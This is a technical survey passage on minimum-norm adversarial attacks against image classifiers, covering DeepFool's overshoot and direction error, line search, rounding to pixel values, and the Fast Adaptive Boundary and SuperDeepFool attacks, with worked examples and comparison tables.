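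DeepFool also ignores the pixel range when it computes a step, and implementations then clip any pixel that has left the range. Croce and Hein instead calculate the nearest point on the linearised boundary that lies within the range. For a linear classifier, clipping adds steps but does not make the final perturbation longer than necessary. Suppose the two-pixel classifier has w = (3, 4) and margin 2, and the second pixel has a brightness of only 0.1. Clipping reduces the ideal change of (−0.24, −0.32) to (−0.24, −0.1), which leaves a margin of 0.88. Each further step removes 36% of the remaining margin, and the perturbation approaches (−0.533, −0.1), the shortest one allowed. In general, each pixel moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches its limit, as in the exact solution. A neural network's gradient changes between steps, so clipping can also alter the perturbation's direction.

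An implementation that considers only ten rival classes can move the input toward the wrong boundary. A line search cannot correct this, since it shortens the perturbation without changing its direction.

### Fooling rates and cosines

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool for both kinds of excess. To detect overshoot, they ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18, scaled each perturbation by 100 factors γ between 0 and 1, and recorded the fooling rate, the share of images still misclassified. If each perturbation crosses the boundary only once as it is lengthened, the fooling rate at γ is the share that have crossed by that fraction of their length. For minimal perturbations, the rate should collapse as soon as γ drops below 1. DeepFool's rate fell sharply only near 0.9, so a typical perturbation was about a tenth too long in its own direction. The factor of 1.02 alone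 would have put the fall at 0.98.

On three CIFAR-10 networks, the measured cosine between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient was 0.89 (an angle of about 27 degrees) for LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 (about 82 degrees) for ResNet-18 and 0.21 (about 78 degrees) for WideResNet-28-10, a wider 28-layer network. On the two modern networks, the perturbations were closer to parallel with the boundary than perpendicular to it.

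The contrast with LeNet may help explain why DeepFool looked so accurate in 2015. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with the slower penalised method only on small networks, including two versions of LeNet. If direction errors are small on such networks, that comparison could not have revealed them.

### Which part is larger

Based on these measurements, direction error probably accounts for most of DeepFool's excess length. On a standard WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, DeepFool's median length was 0.26, against 0.09 for the best attack. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the medians were 0.31 and 0.09. Removing a tenth of DeepFool's length would reduce its medians only to about 0.23 and 0.28. By this estimate, overshoot makes up roughly 15% of the excess and direction error the rest.

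The estimate combines a fooling rate from one network with medians from two others. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues provide a better test in an appendix, where they add a line search to DeepFool on four CIFAR-10 networks. The resulting reduction in the median is an estimate of the overshoot. The table compares it with the total excess over the smallest median that any attack reached in the same appendix.

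| Network | DeepFool | With line search | Best attack | Overshoot as a share of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 30% |
| R1, adversarially trained | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 48% |
| R2, adversarially trained | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 40% |
| R3, adversarially trained | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 72% |

Direction error makes up more of the excess length than overshoot on the standard network and on R2. The two are about equal on R1, and overshoot is larger on R3. The original inference is therefore right about which part is larger on the standard network but overstates the difference, and it doesn't hold for adversarially trained networks in general. The true minimum may be lower than the best attack's median, in which case direction error's share is larger than the one in the table.

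The medians in the first row are rounded to two decimals, so the 30% could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. The difference between medians is also not the same as the median difference for individual images. The paper reports two medians for DeepFool on a standard WideResNet-28-10, 0.26 in the main comparison and 0.19 in the appendix, without explaining why they differ. If a line search removed the same proportion from 0.26, overshoot would make up 24% of the excess.

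The cosines are a poor guide to the size of the direction error. On the WideResNet, the line-searched length was 0.16 and the cosine was 0.21, which would give a minimal distance of 0.034 if the boundary were flat. The best attack found a much larger distance, 0.09. The ratio of 0.09 to 0.16 would correspond to an angle of 56 degrees, while a cosine of 0.21 corresponds to 78 degrees. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the boundary is not flat over such distances. Mickisch and colleagues cite earlier evidence that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions but curved in a few, and a strongly tilted perturbation may end on a curved part.

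The cosines may also depend on where the gradient is measured. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe shortening each perturbation to the boundary before computing the cosine, but the caption of their table of cosines puts the gradient at the full end point x + r. If the gradient changes direction between the boundary and that point, the cosines in the table differ from those the formula requires. The paper's histogram for ResNet-18, which uses the boundary point, also shows that DeepFool's cosines are not concentrated near 1, so the alignment is low even if the exact values are uncertain.

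Direction error can distort a comparison of networks more than overshoot does when researchers use DeepFool. In the appendix, the line search shortened DeepFool's median by 15% to 19% on all four networks, so overshoot alone would barely affect their order. The direction error varied much more. After the line search, DeepFool's median was still 78% above the best attack's on the standard network but only 9% above it on R3. As a result, R2 appeared more robust than R3 under DeepFool, with or without the line search, while all five other attacks in the appendix gave the opposite order.

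## Shrinking a finished perturbation: line search, pixel removal and rounding

A line search shortens a perturbation r after the attack has finished. It keeps the direction of r and looks for the smallest multiple tr that still changes the label. It needs forward passes but no gradients. Multiplying r by t multiplies its ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes by t, so the same search works for all three norms. But the search does not lower the ℓ0 count, and it usually leaves fractional brightness levels that an ordinary image file cannot store. Fixing these two problems requires methods that treat each pixel separately.

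### Bisection

The simplest line search is bisection. It starts with the interval from t = 0, the original image, to t = 1, the adversarial image, and tests the midpoint. If the midpoint has the original label, it becomes the new lower end of the interval. Otherwise it becomes the new upper end. The search then repeats on the new interval.

After every halving, the margin is still positive at the lower end of the interval and zero or negative at the upper end, so by continuity the interval contains a crossing of the decision boundary. After k forward passes the interval has width 2^−k, so its upper end is past a crossing by at most that fraction of the original perturbation's length. Seven passes bring the error below 1%, and ten bring it below 0.1%. The search should return the upper end rather than the midpoint, because the classifier is known to mislabel the image at the upper end. That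 image's distance from the clean image is therefore a valid upper bound on the minimal perturbation.

In the ellipse example, DeepFool's first step from (1, 0.5) was (0.2, 0.4), and the margin at (1, 0.5) + t(0.2, 0.4) is 2 − 2t − 0.68t². Bisection proceeds as follows.

| Pass | t tested | Margin | Smallest misclassified t so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.830 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.118 | 1 |
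| 3 | 0.875 | −0.271 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | −0.074 | 0.8125 |
| 5 | 0.7813 | 0.022 | 0.8125 |
| 6 | 0.7969 | −0.026 | 0.7969 |
| 7 | 0.7891 | −0.002 | 0.7891 |

Scaling the perturbation by 0.789 puts it exactly on the decision boundary and cuts its length from 0.447 to 0.353. This is still 0.003 above the true minimum of 0.350 because the perturbation's direction is slightly off, which more line search passes cannot correct.

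On real networks this remainder can be large. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a line search to DeepFool and several newer attacks on the same four CIFAR-10 networks. It lowered the median length by at most 0.01 for DDN and ALMA, two attacks that adjust the perturbation's size while they run. It made no difference to the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack or to Pintor and colleagues' fast minimum-norm attack, which already end with a search of this kind. Yet on the adversarially trained network R1, the fast minimum-norm attack's median was 1.10, about 55% longer than ALMA's 0.71, and a line search could not reduce that excess.

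### When the line crosses the boundary more than once

Bisection finds a crossing, but not necessarily the first one. Suppose the label changes at t = 0.3, changes back at 0.45 and changes again at 0.8. The label at the first test point, 0.5, is the original one, so the search discards the lower half of the line, including the crossing at 0.3. It then converges on 0.8 and returns a perturbation about 2.7 times as long as necessary in that direction. All of the excess is overshoot, which is measured from the first crossing.

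This cannot happen if the region with the original label is convex, because a straight line that leaves a convex region never re-enters it. With a neural network, that region may not be convex. A more careful search could test 20 evenly spaced multiples of the perturbation, take the smallest one that changes the label and bisect the gap just below it. This takes 20 extra passes and can still miss a misclassified stretch shorter than a twentieth of the line.

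Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used a grid of this kind to measure DeepFool's fooling rates, but we can't tell from rates pooled over many images how many individual lines crossed the boundary more than once. The risk is probably greatest for attacks that start from a very distant image, such as random noise, because a longer line has more room for extra crossings.

### Interpolation and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

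Bisection ignores how close each end of the interval is to a tie. A white-box attacker knows the scores and can use them to guess where the crossing lies. Let g be the score of the new class minus the score of the original class. It is negative at the original image, which the formulas below call "orig", and positive at the adversarial image, "out". If g changes at a constant rate along the line, then moving back from the adversarial image by a fraction b of the way gives

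g(out) − b(g(out) − g(orig))

Setting this to zero gives the interpolation rule:

b = g(out) / (g(out) − g(orig))

Since g(orig) is negative, the denominator is larger than the numerator, so b lies between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein use this rule for the final search of their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, but their printed formula adds g(orig) in the denominator instead of subtracting it. In the ellipse example, g(out) is 0.68 and g(orig) is −2, so the correct rule gives b = 0.68/2.68 = 0.254. The printed formula would give b = −0.52, which would lengthen the perturbation by about half instead of shortening it.

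The final search applies the rule three times, using one forward pass each time. The new point replaces the adversarial end of the interval if g is positive there, and the original end if g is negative. The rest of the attack takes two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, so for a run of 100 iterations, the final search adds 1% to the number of passes.

The ellipse example shows the rule's weakness. The first interpolation keeps 0.746 of the perturbation, where the margin is still 0.129, so the point has the original label and replaces the original end. The second keeps 0.787, with a margin of 0.006, and the third keeps 0.788, with a margin of 0.0003. All three points fall just short of the boundary at 0.7886. The search has located the crossing almost exactly, but the adversarial end never moved, so the attack would return the full perturbation. Three bisections would have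 reduced it to 0.875 of its full length.

The cause is the curvature of the margin. When the margin falls faster and faster along the line, it lies above the chord between its two end values. It is therefore still positive where the chord reaches zero, so every interpolated point lands on the original side. The same curvature makes a single linearised step overshoot. When the margin falls more and more slowly, the interpolated points land on the adversarial side, and each one shortens the perturbation.

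This procedure is the method of false position from numerical analysis, and the Illinois algorithm is a simple remedy. When the same end of the interval stays in place twice in a row, the algorithm halves the stored value of g at that end before the next interpolation. In the ellipse example, the third point then lands at 0.790, just beyond the boundary, and three passes remove nearly all of the overshoot.

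The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack normally starts its final search much closer to the boundary than in this example. After each success, it moves the image 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there, and the final search starts from the closest misclassified point in the run. If that point were at 0.80 in the ellipse example, three interpolations would again fall short, and three bisections, at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, would also find no misclassified point. But the remaining overshoot would be only 1.4%. This may be why the extra line search by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues didn't change the attack's medians.

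### Searching with labels alone

Bisection also works for black-box attackers who see only the label. Their main concern is the number of queries. A query is one forward or backward pass through the attacked model, but these attackers can make only forward passes.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, build bisection into every iteration of such an attack. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as the original blended with random noise, and repeats three steps:

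1. It bisects the line to the original image and keeps the misclassified end.
2. It adds many small random offsets to this point and submits the results. It then averages the offsets, counting an offset as positive if the label is wrong and as negative if the label is the original one. The average approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
3. It moves in that direction, halving the step until the new image is misclassified.

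The bisection is necessary because the second step works only near the boundary. Deep inside the misclassified region, all the small offsets would produce a wrong label, so their average would contain no information about the boundary. Each bisection removes overshoot only along its own line, but the third step changes the line, so the attack as a whole also reduces direction error.

Chen and colleagues stop each bisection when the interval is narrower than d^−(q+1), where d is the number of values in the image and q = 1 − 1/p for the ℓp norm. In the ℓ2 norm, each bisection takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first direction estimate takes 100 queries and later ones take more, so the bisections use a fairly small share of the total. On a CIFAR-10 network, their attack reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared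 with 2.78 and 2.07 for two earlier label-only attacks. After 20,000 queries, its median was 0.13, compared with 0.27 and 0.29 for the earlier attacks.

In the ℓ∞ norm, HopSkipJump clips the perturbation instead of scaling it. It limits the change to each pixel to some value c and bisects on c, which trims the largest changes and leaves the smaller ones intact. In the ellipse example, clipping the step (0.2, 0.4) reaches the boundary at (0.2, 0.3), with an ℓ∞ size of 0.300. Scaling the same step reaches it at (0.158, 0.315), with a size of 0.315. The true ℓ∞ minimum is 0.272. Clipping changes the direction of the perturbation, so it can remove some direction error that a line search would leave.

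Returning to the boundary in every iteration is not always worth the queries. *Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a label-only attack that never estimates a perpendicular direction. Each point it tests forms a triangle with the original image and the current adversarial image, with angles chosen so that the new point is closer to the original. If the classifier mislabels that point, the attack continues from there, whether or not the point is near the boundary.

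In an ablation, Wang and colleagues added bisection steps to every iteration and measured the attack's success rate on ImageNet photographs within 1,000 queries. The success rate was highest with no bisection steps and fell as more were added. Without bisection, the attack succeeded on 100% of the images when the root-mean-square change per value was limited to 0.1, 94.0% at a limit of 0.05, and 51.5% at 0.01. Bisection lowered the success rate most clearly at the strictest limit, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 3.9.

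Each iteration of the Triangle Attack takes only a handful of queries, so adding even a few bisection steps greatly reduces the number of iterations that fit within the query limit. HopSkipJump, by contrast, already uses at least 100 queries per iteration and relies on being near the boundary. The ablation also isn't evidence against a single bisection at the end of a run, which would take about 10 of the 1,000 queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the Triangle Attack stayed below 60% success at the smallest perturbation size allowed, while the best competing attack reached 92%. When Wang and colleagues switched to estimating directions after the first 2,000 queries, their attack reached 95% with 7,000 queries.

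### Removing pixels that aren't needed

Scaling a perturbation by a positive t doesn't change its ℓ0 count, because nonzero entries stay nonzero. To lower the count, an attack has to set some entries to exactly zero.

For a linear classifier, restoring pixels to their original values in order of their contribution, smallest first, removes as many as possible from the perturbation. Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and the perturbation changes four pixels, which lower the margin by 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The total is 2.3, a surplus of 0.3. Restoring the last pixel leaves 2.2, which is still enough to change the label, but restoring the third as well leaves 1.9, which is not.

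A line search would use up the same surplus by multiplying all four changes by 0.87, and every pixel would then be necessary. The order of the two procedures therefore matters, except for pixels that contribute nothing or push the margin the wrong way, which an attack can remove even when the perturbation ends exactly on the boundary.

In a neural network, each pixel's contribution depends on the others, so a ranking of pixels is only approximate. A white-box attacker can compute one from a single gradient by multiplying each pixel's change by its gradient entry. The attacker then bisects on the number of pixels to restore, which takes about 12 forward passes for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The search may not find the largest removable set, because the label may switch back and forth as the attacker restores more pixels, as it does along a line that crosses the boundary several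 times.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, rank the values using labels alone. They first run Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest and measures the distance by bisection. They then set small random groups of changes to zero and check the label each time. If the image is still misclassified, they raise the unimportance score of each value in the group; otherwise they lower it. Finally, they use bisection to find the lowest score threshold at which restoring every value above it to the original still leaves the image misclassified.

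Sign-OPT on its own changes every value. The tests used 100 images from each dataset and gave both methods the same total number of queries. The combined method uses a quarter of its queries for the ranking, so it has fewer left for finding a good direction.

| Dataset | Queries | Values left unchanged | Median ℓ2, Sign-OPT alone | Median ℓ2, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 46.9% | 1.54 | 1.41 |
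| MNIST | 8,000 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| MNIST | 14,000 | 30.3% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 33.8% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 18.2% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 7.5% | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Sign-OPT's perturbations already end very close to the boundary, so there was almost no room to remove changes that helped cross it. Most of the removed changes must have been useless or harmful, which is plausible for a direction estimated from random trials. As the number of queries grew, Sign-OPT's estimate improved and fewer values could be removed. When queries were scarce, removal also shortened the perturbation slightly. A line search could not have done this, because the gain came from changing the perturbation's direction.

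On ImageNet, at 160,000 queries, Zhou and colleagues left 10.2% of the values unchanged and report a median perturbation length of 0.32, against 1.21 for Sign-OPT alone. Removal could explain this difference only if those values had accounted for over 90% of the perturbation's squared length, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

Most image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 (about 0.004) apart. Attacks usually treat the values as continuous, so saving the result as an image requires rounding it.

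Rounding to the nearest level erases every change smaller than half a level, and minimal perturbations consist largely of such changes. The best attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 found perturbations with a median ℓ2 length of 0.09. Over the image's 150,528 values, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.06 levels, so rounding would restore almost all of them to their original values. A storable image within this distance can differ from the original in at most 526 values, by one level each. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so a perturbation of the same length makes a root-mean-square change of 0.41 levels, and part of it survives rounding.

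Even when the individual changes are large, rounding shifts each value by up to half a level and moves the margin slightly up or down. If upward and downward shifts of the margin are equally likely, about half of the images exactly on the boundary get their original label back. A line search makes the problem worse because it removes the overshoot that would have helped keep the image across the boundary after rounding.

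In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) model the perturbation as a random vector of fixed length. They find that rounding shortens it on average when its mean squared change is below 0.08 squared levels, or a typical change of 0.28 of a level, and lengthens it above that. The fast gradient sign method is an extreme case because it changes every value by the same amount, ε. Rounding erases the whole perturbation if ε is less than half a level, and increases every change to a full level if ε is between half a level and a full level.

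Carlini and Wagner noticed the problem in 2016 and described the damage as slight, but they based this assessment on MNIST, where perturbations are much larger. An ℓ2 length of 1.1 on an MNIST image corresponds to a typical change of 10 levels per pixel. When rounding made an attack worse, they tried changing one value at a time by whole levels. All the success rates they report are for rounded images.

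Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) found much greater damage from rounding when they tested 20 open-source attack tools in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. Rounding lowered the success rate of 14 tools, eight of them by more than 50 percentage points, and in the worst cases from 100% to about 10%. Only one of the affected tools, an implementation of the fast gradient sign method, could avoid the problem through its settings. Three others could reduce it by running longer or making larger changes, and the remaining ten could do neither. Bu and colleagues propose a black-box attack that searches only among images with whole-number pixel values, so its results need no rounding.

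Unrounded distances are well defined and can be used to study the shape of a decision boundary, but they are unsuitable for estimating the risk from uploaded image files, because the nearest adversarial image that can be stored may be much further away. Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on attacks from major computer vision conferences in 2019 and found that 88% of them produced images with fractional values. They point out that checking for whole numbers would block most of these attacks. In contrast, the organisers of a 2017 competition on attacks and defences had assumed that an attacker can feed exact decimal values into the network.

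Bonnet and colleagues' solution is to choose the direction of rounding for each value. A change of 0.4 levels can become either 0 or 1, and a change of −0.3 can become either −1 or 0. With n values there are about 2^n combinations, far too many to test. In a follow-up, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, explain how to make the choice separately for each value. They define a loss that is negative when the image is misclassified and compute its gradient at the unrounded adversarial image. If the aim is a short ℓ2 length, the method picks, for each value i, whichever of the two whole numbers ℓ makes

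ℓ² + λ g_i ℓ

smaller. Here g_i is the gradient entry for that value, and λ sets how much weight misclassification has relative to length. At λ = 0, every value takes the option closer to the original image. As λ grows, the values with the steepest gradients switch first to the option that lowers the loss. Because the gradient is only an approximation, a bisection over λ checks the label of each rounded image with a forward pass and looks for the smallest λ that works.

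Suppose three values have changes of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.3 levels and gradient entries of −3, −1 and 0.5, and the loss is linear and equals 1.7 at the original image. The unrounded perturbation lowers the loss to −0.05, just past the boundary. Ordinary rounding turns all three changes into zero and restores the original image. With λ = 0.5, the method raises the first value by a full level and leaves the other two at their original values. The loss is then −1.3, so the rounded image is misclassified. An image file can store this perturbation, but it is longer than the unrounded one, at 1 level instead of 0.64.

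Bonnet and colleagues tested this kind of rounding on ImageNet photographs attacked with an ℓ2 version of projected gradient descent. The table shows the success rate after rounding and the average length of the rounded perturbations.

| Network | Success after rounding | Average ℓ2 length, in levels | Length on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 81 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 88.0% | 88 | 0.35 |
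| EfficientNet, adversarially trained | 71.8% | 112 | 0.44 |

The failures include images on which the attack had not succeeded before rounding, so these rates may understate the method's reliability. A length of 81 levels allows changes to at most 6,561 of the 150,528 values, or about 4%. Optimised rounding therefore tends to produce sparse perturbations, although it isn't designed to lower the ℓ0 count.

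Bonnet and colleagues also ran DDN, which can round its image to the nearest levels after every step. On EfficientNet-b0, it succeeded on 83.2% of the images, and its perturbations had an average length of 186 levels, about twice that of projected gradient descent with optimised rounding at the end. Both attacks were limited to 200 iterations, but they are different attacks, so rounding may not account for the whole difference in length.

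## Correcting the direction: attacks that keep returning to the original input

A line search removes overshoot, but it can't turn a perturbation towards a nearer part of the boundary. That requires new gradients and the original image, which DeepFool doesn't use after its first step. Three later attacks keep using the original image. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack biases every step towards it, SuperDeepFool uses it to correct the direction of DeepFool's perturbation, and the Brendel-Bethge attack moves along the boundary towards it.

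### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Each iteration of Croce and Hein's attack begins as in DeepFool. The attack linearises the boundary with every rival class at the current point x_i and picks the nearest of these planes. It then projects both x_i and the original image x_0 onto that plane, which means finding the point on the plane nearest to each. Projecting x_i is essentially DeepFool's step. The projection of x_0 would be the minimal adversarial example if the true boundary were this plane.

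Both projections respect the pixel range exactly. In the ℓ2 norm, every pixel moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches its limit, so the attack only has to compute how far the remaining pixels must move. This computation takes about as long as sorting the pixels. In the earlier two-pixel example with a dark second pixel, DeepFool's clipped steps approach the solution gradually, while the exact projection reaches it in one step. If no image within the pixel range lies on the plane, the attack moves to the corner of the range closest to the plane.

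Let δ_i and δ_0 be the steps from x_i and x_0 to the plane. The next point is a weighted average:

x_{i+1} = (1 − α)(x_i + ηδ_i) + α(x_0 + ηδ_0)

α = min{ ‖δ_i‖_p / (‖δ_i‖_p + ‖δ_0‖_p), α_max }

The plane comes from a gradient at x_i, so it approximates the boundary well only near x_i. If x_i is close to the plane, α is small and the attack stays near x_i, where the approximation is reliable. A larger distance gives the original image more weight, up to α_max, which is 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on the reduced version of ImageNet. With η = 1, the average lies on the plane and within the pixel range. Croce and Hein extrapolate slightly, with η = 1.05 or 1.3, to help the attack cross the boundary sooner. They then clip any pixel that has left its range.

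Whenever the new point is misclassified, the attack stores it if it is the closest so far. It then takes a backward step, replacing the point with

(1 − β)x_0 + βx_{i+1}, with β = 0.9

The backward step also corrects the direction. Suppose the boundary is flat and the perturbation ends on it. The perturbation then has a part perpendicular to the boundary and a part parallel to it, which does not help reach the boundary. The backward step shrinks both parts by 10%. The projection from x_i restores the perpendicular part but does not change the parallel part, and the pull towards x_0 removes another 9% of the parallel part. With η = 1, each iteration removes about 18% of the parallel part, and less than 2% is left after 20 iterations.

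In the ellipse example, the first iteration starts at the original point, (1, 0.5), so the two projections coincide. The extrapolated step leads to (1.21, 0.92), 0.470 away, and the backward step leads to (1.189, 0.878), which is still misclassified. The plane there is 0.067 from the current point and 0.352 from the original. The formula for α gives 0.16, which the limit reduces to 0.1. The next point, (1.162, 0.815), is also misclassified and is only 0.354 from the original, compared with 0.447 for DeepFool. Nearly all of this early gain comes from removing overshoot, and the direction improves more slowly over later iterations.

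The attack can also restart from a random point whose distance from the original input is half the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far. Restarts make the attack much stronger on some networks. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with an ℓ2 budget of 2, accuracy fell from 15.6% after one start to 1.8% after ten and 0.2% after 100. DeepFool left the network's accuracy at 91.6%.

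Like DeepFool, the attack needs gradients for every class, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, so Croce and Hein offer a version that projects only onto the boundary with one target class. It starts with the highest-scoring wrong class, moves down the ranking at each restart, and counts any misclassification as a success. In their later tests, which drew the targets from the ten highest-scoring classes, this version almost always beat the standard one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

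### Rescaled scores and vanishing gradients

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every label unchanged. Croce and Hein prove that neither operation changes the output of their attack. The distance to a linearised boundary is a gap between scores divided by the length of a gradient, so a common factor cancels. Neither operation changes DeepFool's steps either.

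Attacks that follow the gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, can fail when the model's scores are scaled up. With two classes, this gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by a factor of size 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. The factor is 0.25 at a margin of 1.1. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the margin to 110 and reduces the factor to about 10^−48, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, although the boundary hasn't moved. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become less useful to an attack without the model becoming more robust.

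Croce and Hein found an example in a CIFAR-10 defence that Pang and colleagues proposed in 2020. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss left the model with 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the scores by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and also using a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

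The proof covers only masking that comes from the scale of the scores. If the network's own gradients vanish, for example because it rounds its input, computing the linearised distance requires dividing by zero, and the attack fails as any other gradient method would.

### How much the attack gains

In Croce and Hein's ablation study on the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 was 89.8% under DeepFool, 48.7% under the full attack with one start and 23.8% with 100 starts. Projected gradient descent with 100 starts reduced it further, to 13.8%.

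Their main comparison used six networks, three for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, with five budgets per network. The table gives the accuracy under each attack, averaged over all 30 combinations of network and budget. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Norm | DeepFool | Strongest rival | Fast Adaptive Boundary, 10 starts | Fast Adaptive Boundary, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% (projected gradient descent) | 46.2% | 45.5% |
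| ℓ2 | 56.1% | 37.0% (Linear Region Attack) | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| ℓ1 | 64.5% (SparseFool) | 35.8% (elastic-net attack) | 33.3% | 29.5% |

Much of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack's lead in ℓ2 and ℓ1 comes from one network, the MNIST model trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Without it, the lead over the strongest rival shrinks from 1.4 to 0.7 percentage points in ℓ2, and from 6.3 to 0.5 in ℓ1. On the reduced ImageNet, projected gradient descent led by 0.9 points in ℓ∞ and 1.5 in ℓ2, while the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack led by 2.5 in ℓ1.

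The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack improves more consistently on DeepFool. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, its average ℓ2 perturbations were 0.21, 0.73 and 0.70, about a quarter shorter than DeepFool's. Carlini and Wagner's attack came within 0.01 of these figures but took three times as long as FAB with ten starts. To test 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at five perturbation budgets, projected gradient descent with 100 starts took 31,900 seconds, while FAB took 12,093 seconds with 100 starts and 1,209 with ten.

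### SuperDeepFool's projection

In the ℓ2 norm, a minimal perturbation is parallel to the gradient at its end point. SuperDeepFool takes a perturbation r that fails this test and keeps only the part that lies along the gradient:

r ← (r·g / ‖g‖²) g, with g = ∇f(x_0 + r)

Projecting r onto the line of the gradient gives a perturbation of length ‖r‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between r and that line. If r ends on a flat boundary, a single projection gives the exact minimum.

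On a curved boundary, one could repeat the projection, but this does not ensure that the point stays misclassified. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues prove that repeating it either aligns the perturbation with the gradient or shrinks the perturbation to zero, which returns the point to the original image. They therefore alternate the projection with DeepFool steps, which push the point towards the boundary. SDF(m, n) denotes m DeepFool steps followed by n projections, repeated until the result is misclassified.

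The standard version is SDF(∞, 1). It runs DeepFool until the label changes, then projects once. If the original label has returned, it runs DeepFool from the projected point and projects again. With many classes, g is the difference between the gradients of the new and original classes.

The next table compares the variants. The lengths and gradient counts come from a small CIFAR-10 network, and the cosines come from a ResNet-18. The cosine should be 1 at the minimum.

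| Attack | Median ℓ2 length | Gradients | Cosine on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 | 0.14 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 0.13 | 22 | 0.63 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 0.14 | 26 | 0.61 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 0.11 | 30 | 0.70 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 0.10 | 32 | 0.72 |

Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues chose SDF(∞, 1) based on these measurements. In their geometric interpretation, a full DeepFool run finds the boundary, the gradient there defines a plane, and the projection gives the minimal perturbation for that plane. They justify using a plane by citing earlier findings that boundaries near images have a small mean curvature.

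This interpretation requires a point close to the boundary, and a single DeepFool step may not get that close. This requirement may also explain why three projections in a row did worse than one. Each projection shortens the perturbation and can pull the point back into the original region, where the gradient is less informative about the boundary. Even the best variant is far from perpendicular, since its cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees.

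### Direction and scale as separate repairs

In the ellipse example, DeepFool stops at (1.2, 0.9) with r = (0.2, 0.4), and the gradient there is (−2.4, −7.2). The product r·g is −3.36 and ‖g‖² is 57.6, so the projected perturbation is

(−3.36/57.6)(−2.4, −7.2) = (0.14, 0.42)

The projected perturbation has length 0.443, only slightly less than DeepFool's 0.447. The new point, (1.14, 0.92), has a margin of −0.685 and is still well past the boundary. SuperDeepFool's loop would stop here because the point is misclassified. A line search then scales the perturbation by 0.790, which reduces its length to 0.3496 and matches the true minimum to four digits. Without the projection, the line search gives a length of 0.353.

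SuperDeepFool's projection does not remove the overshoot because its formula uses the gradient at DeepFool's end point but not the score, which amounts to assuming that the point lies on the boundary. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack's projection from x_0 also uses the score. From the same end point, it would give (0.112, 0.335), which has the same direction as SuperDeepFool's perturbation but is shorter, with a length of 0.353.

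On real networks, the projection contributes more. On the standard WideResNet-28-10, a line search alone lowered DeepFool's median from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without a line search and 0.09 with one.

### SuperDeepFool against other minimum-norm attacks

Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool with DeepFool and five newer attacks. One of the newer attacks, ALMA, uses an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty for keeping the original label as the attack runs. Each cell gives the median ℓ2 length, the success rate and the average number of gradient computations per image, in that order.

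| Attack | MNIST, robustly trained | CIFAR-10, standard | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 5.31 (93.4%; 43) | 0.26 (100%; 14) | 0.31 (99.1%; 23) | 1.36 (98.8%; 34) |
| SuperDeepFool | 1.37 (100%; 52) | 0.09 (100%; 25) | 0.09 (100%; 37) | 0.80 (100%; 49) |
| ALMA | 1.26 (100%; 1,000) | 0.10 (100%; 100) | 0.10 (100%; 100) | 0.85 (100%; 100) |
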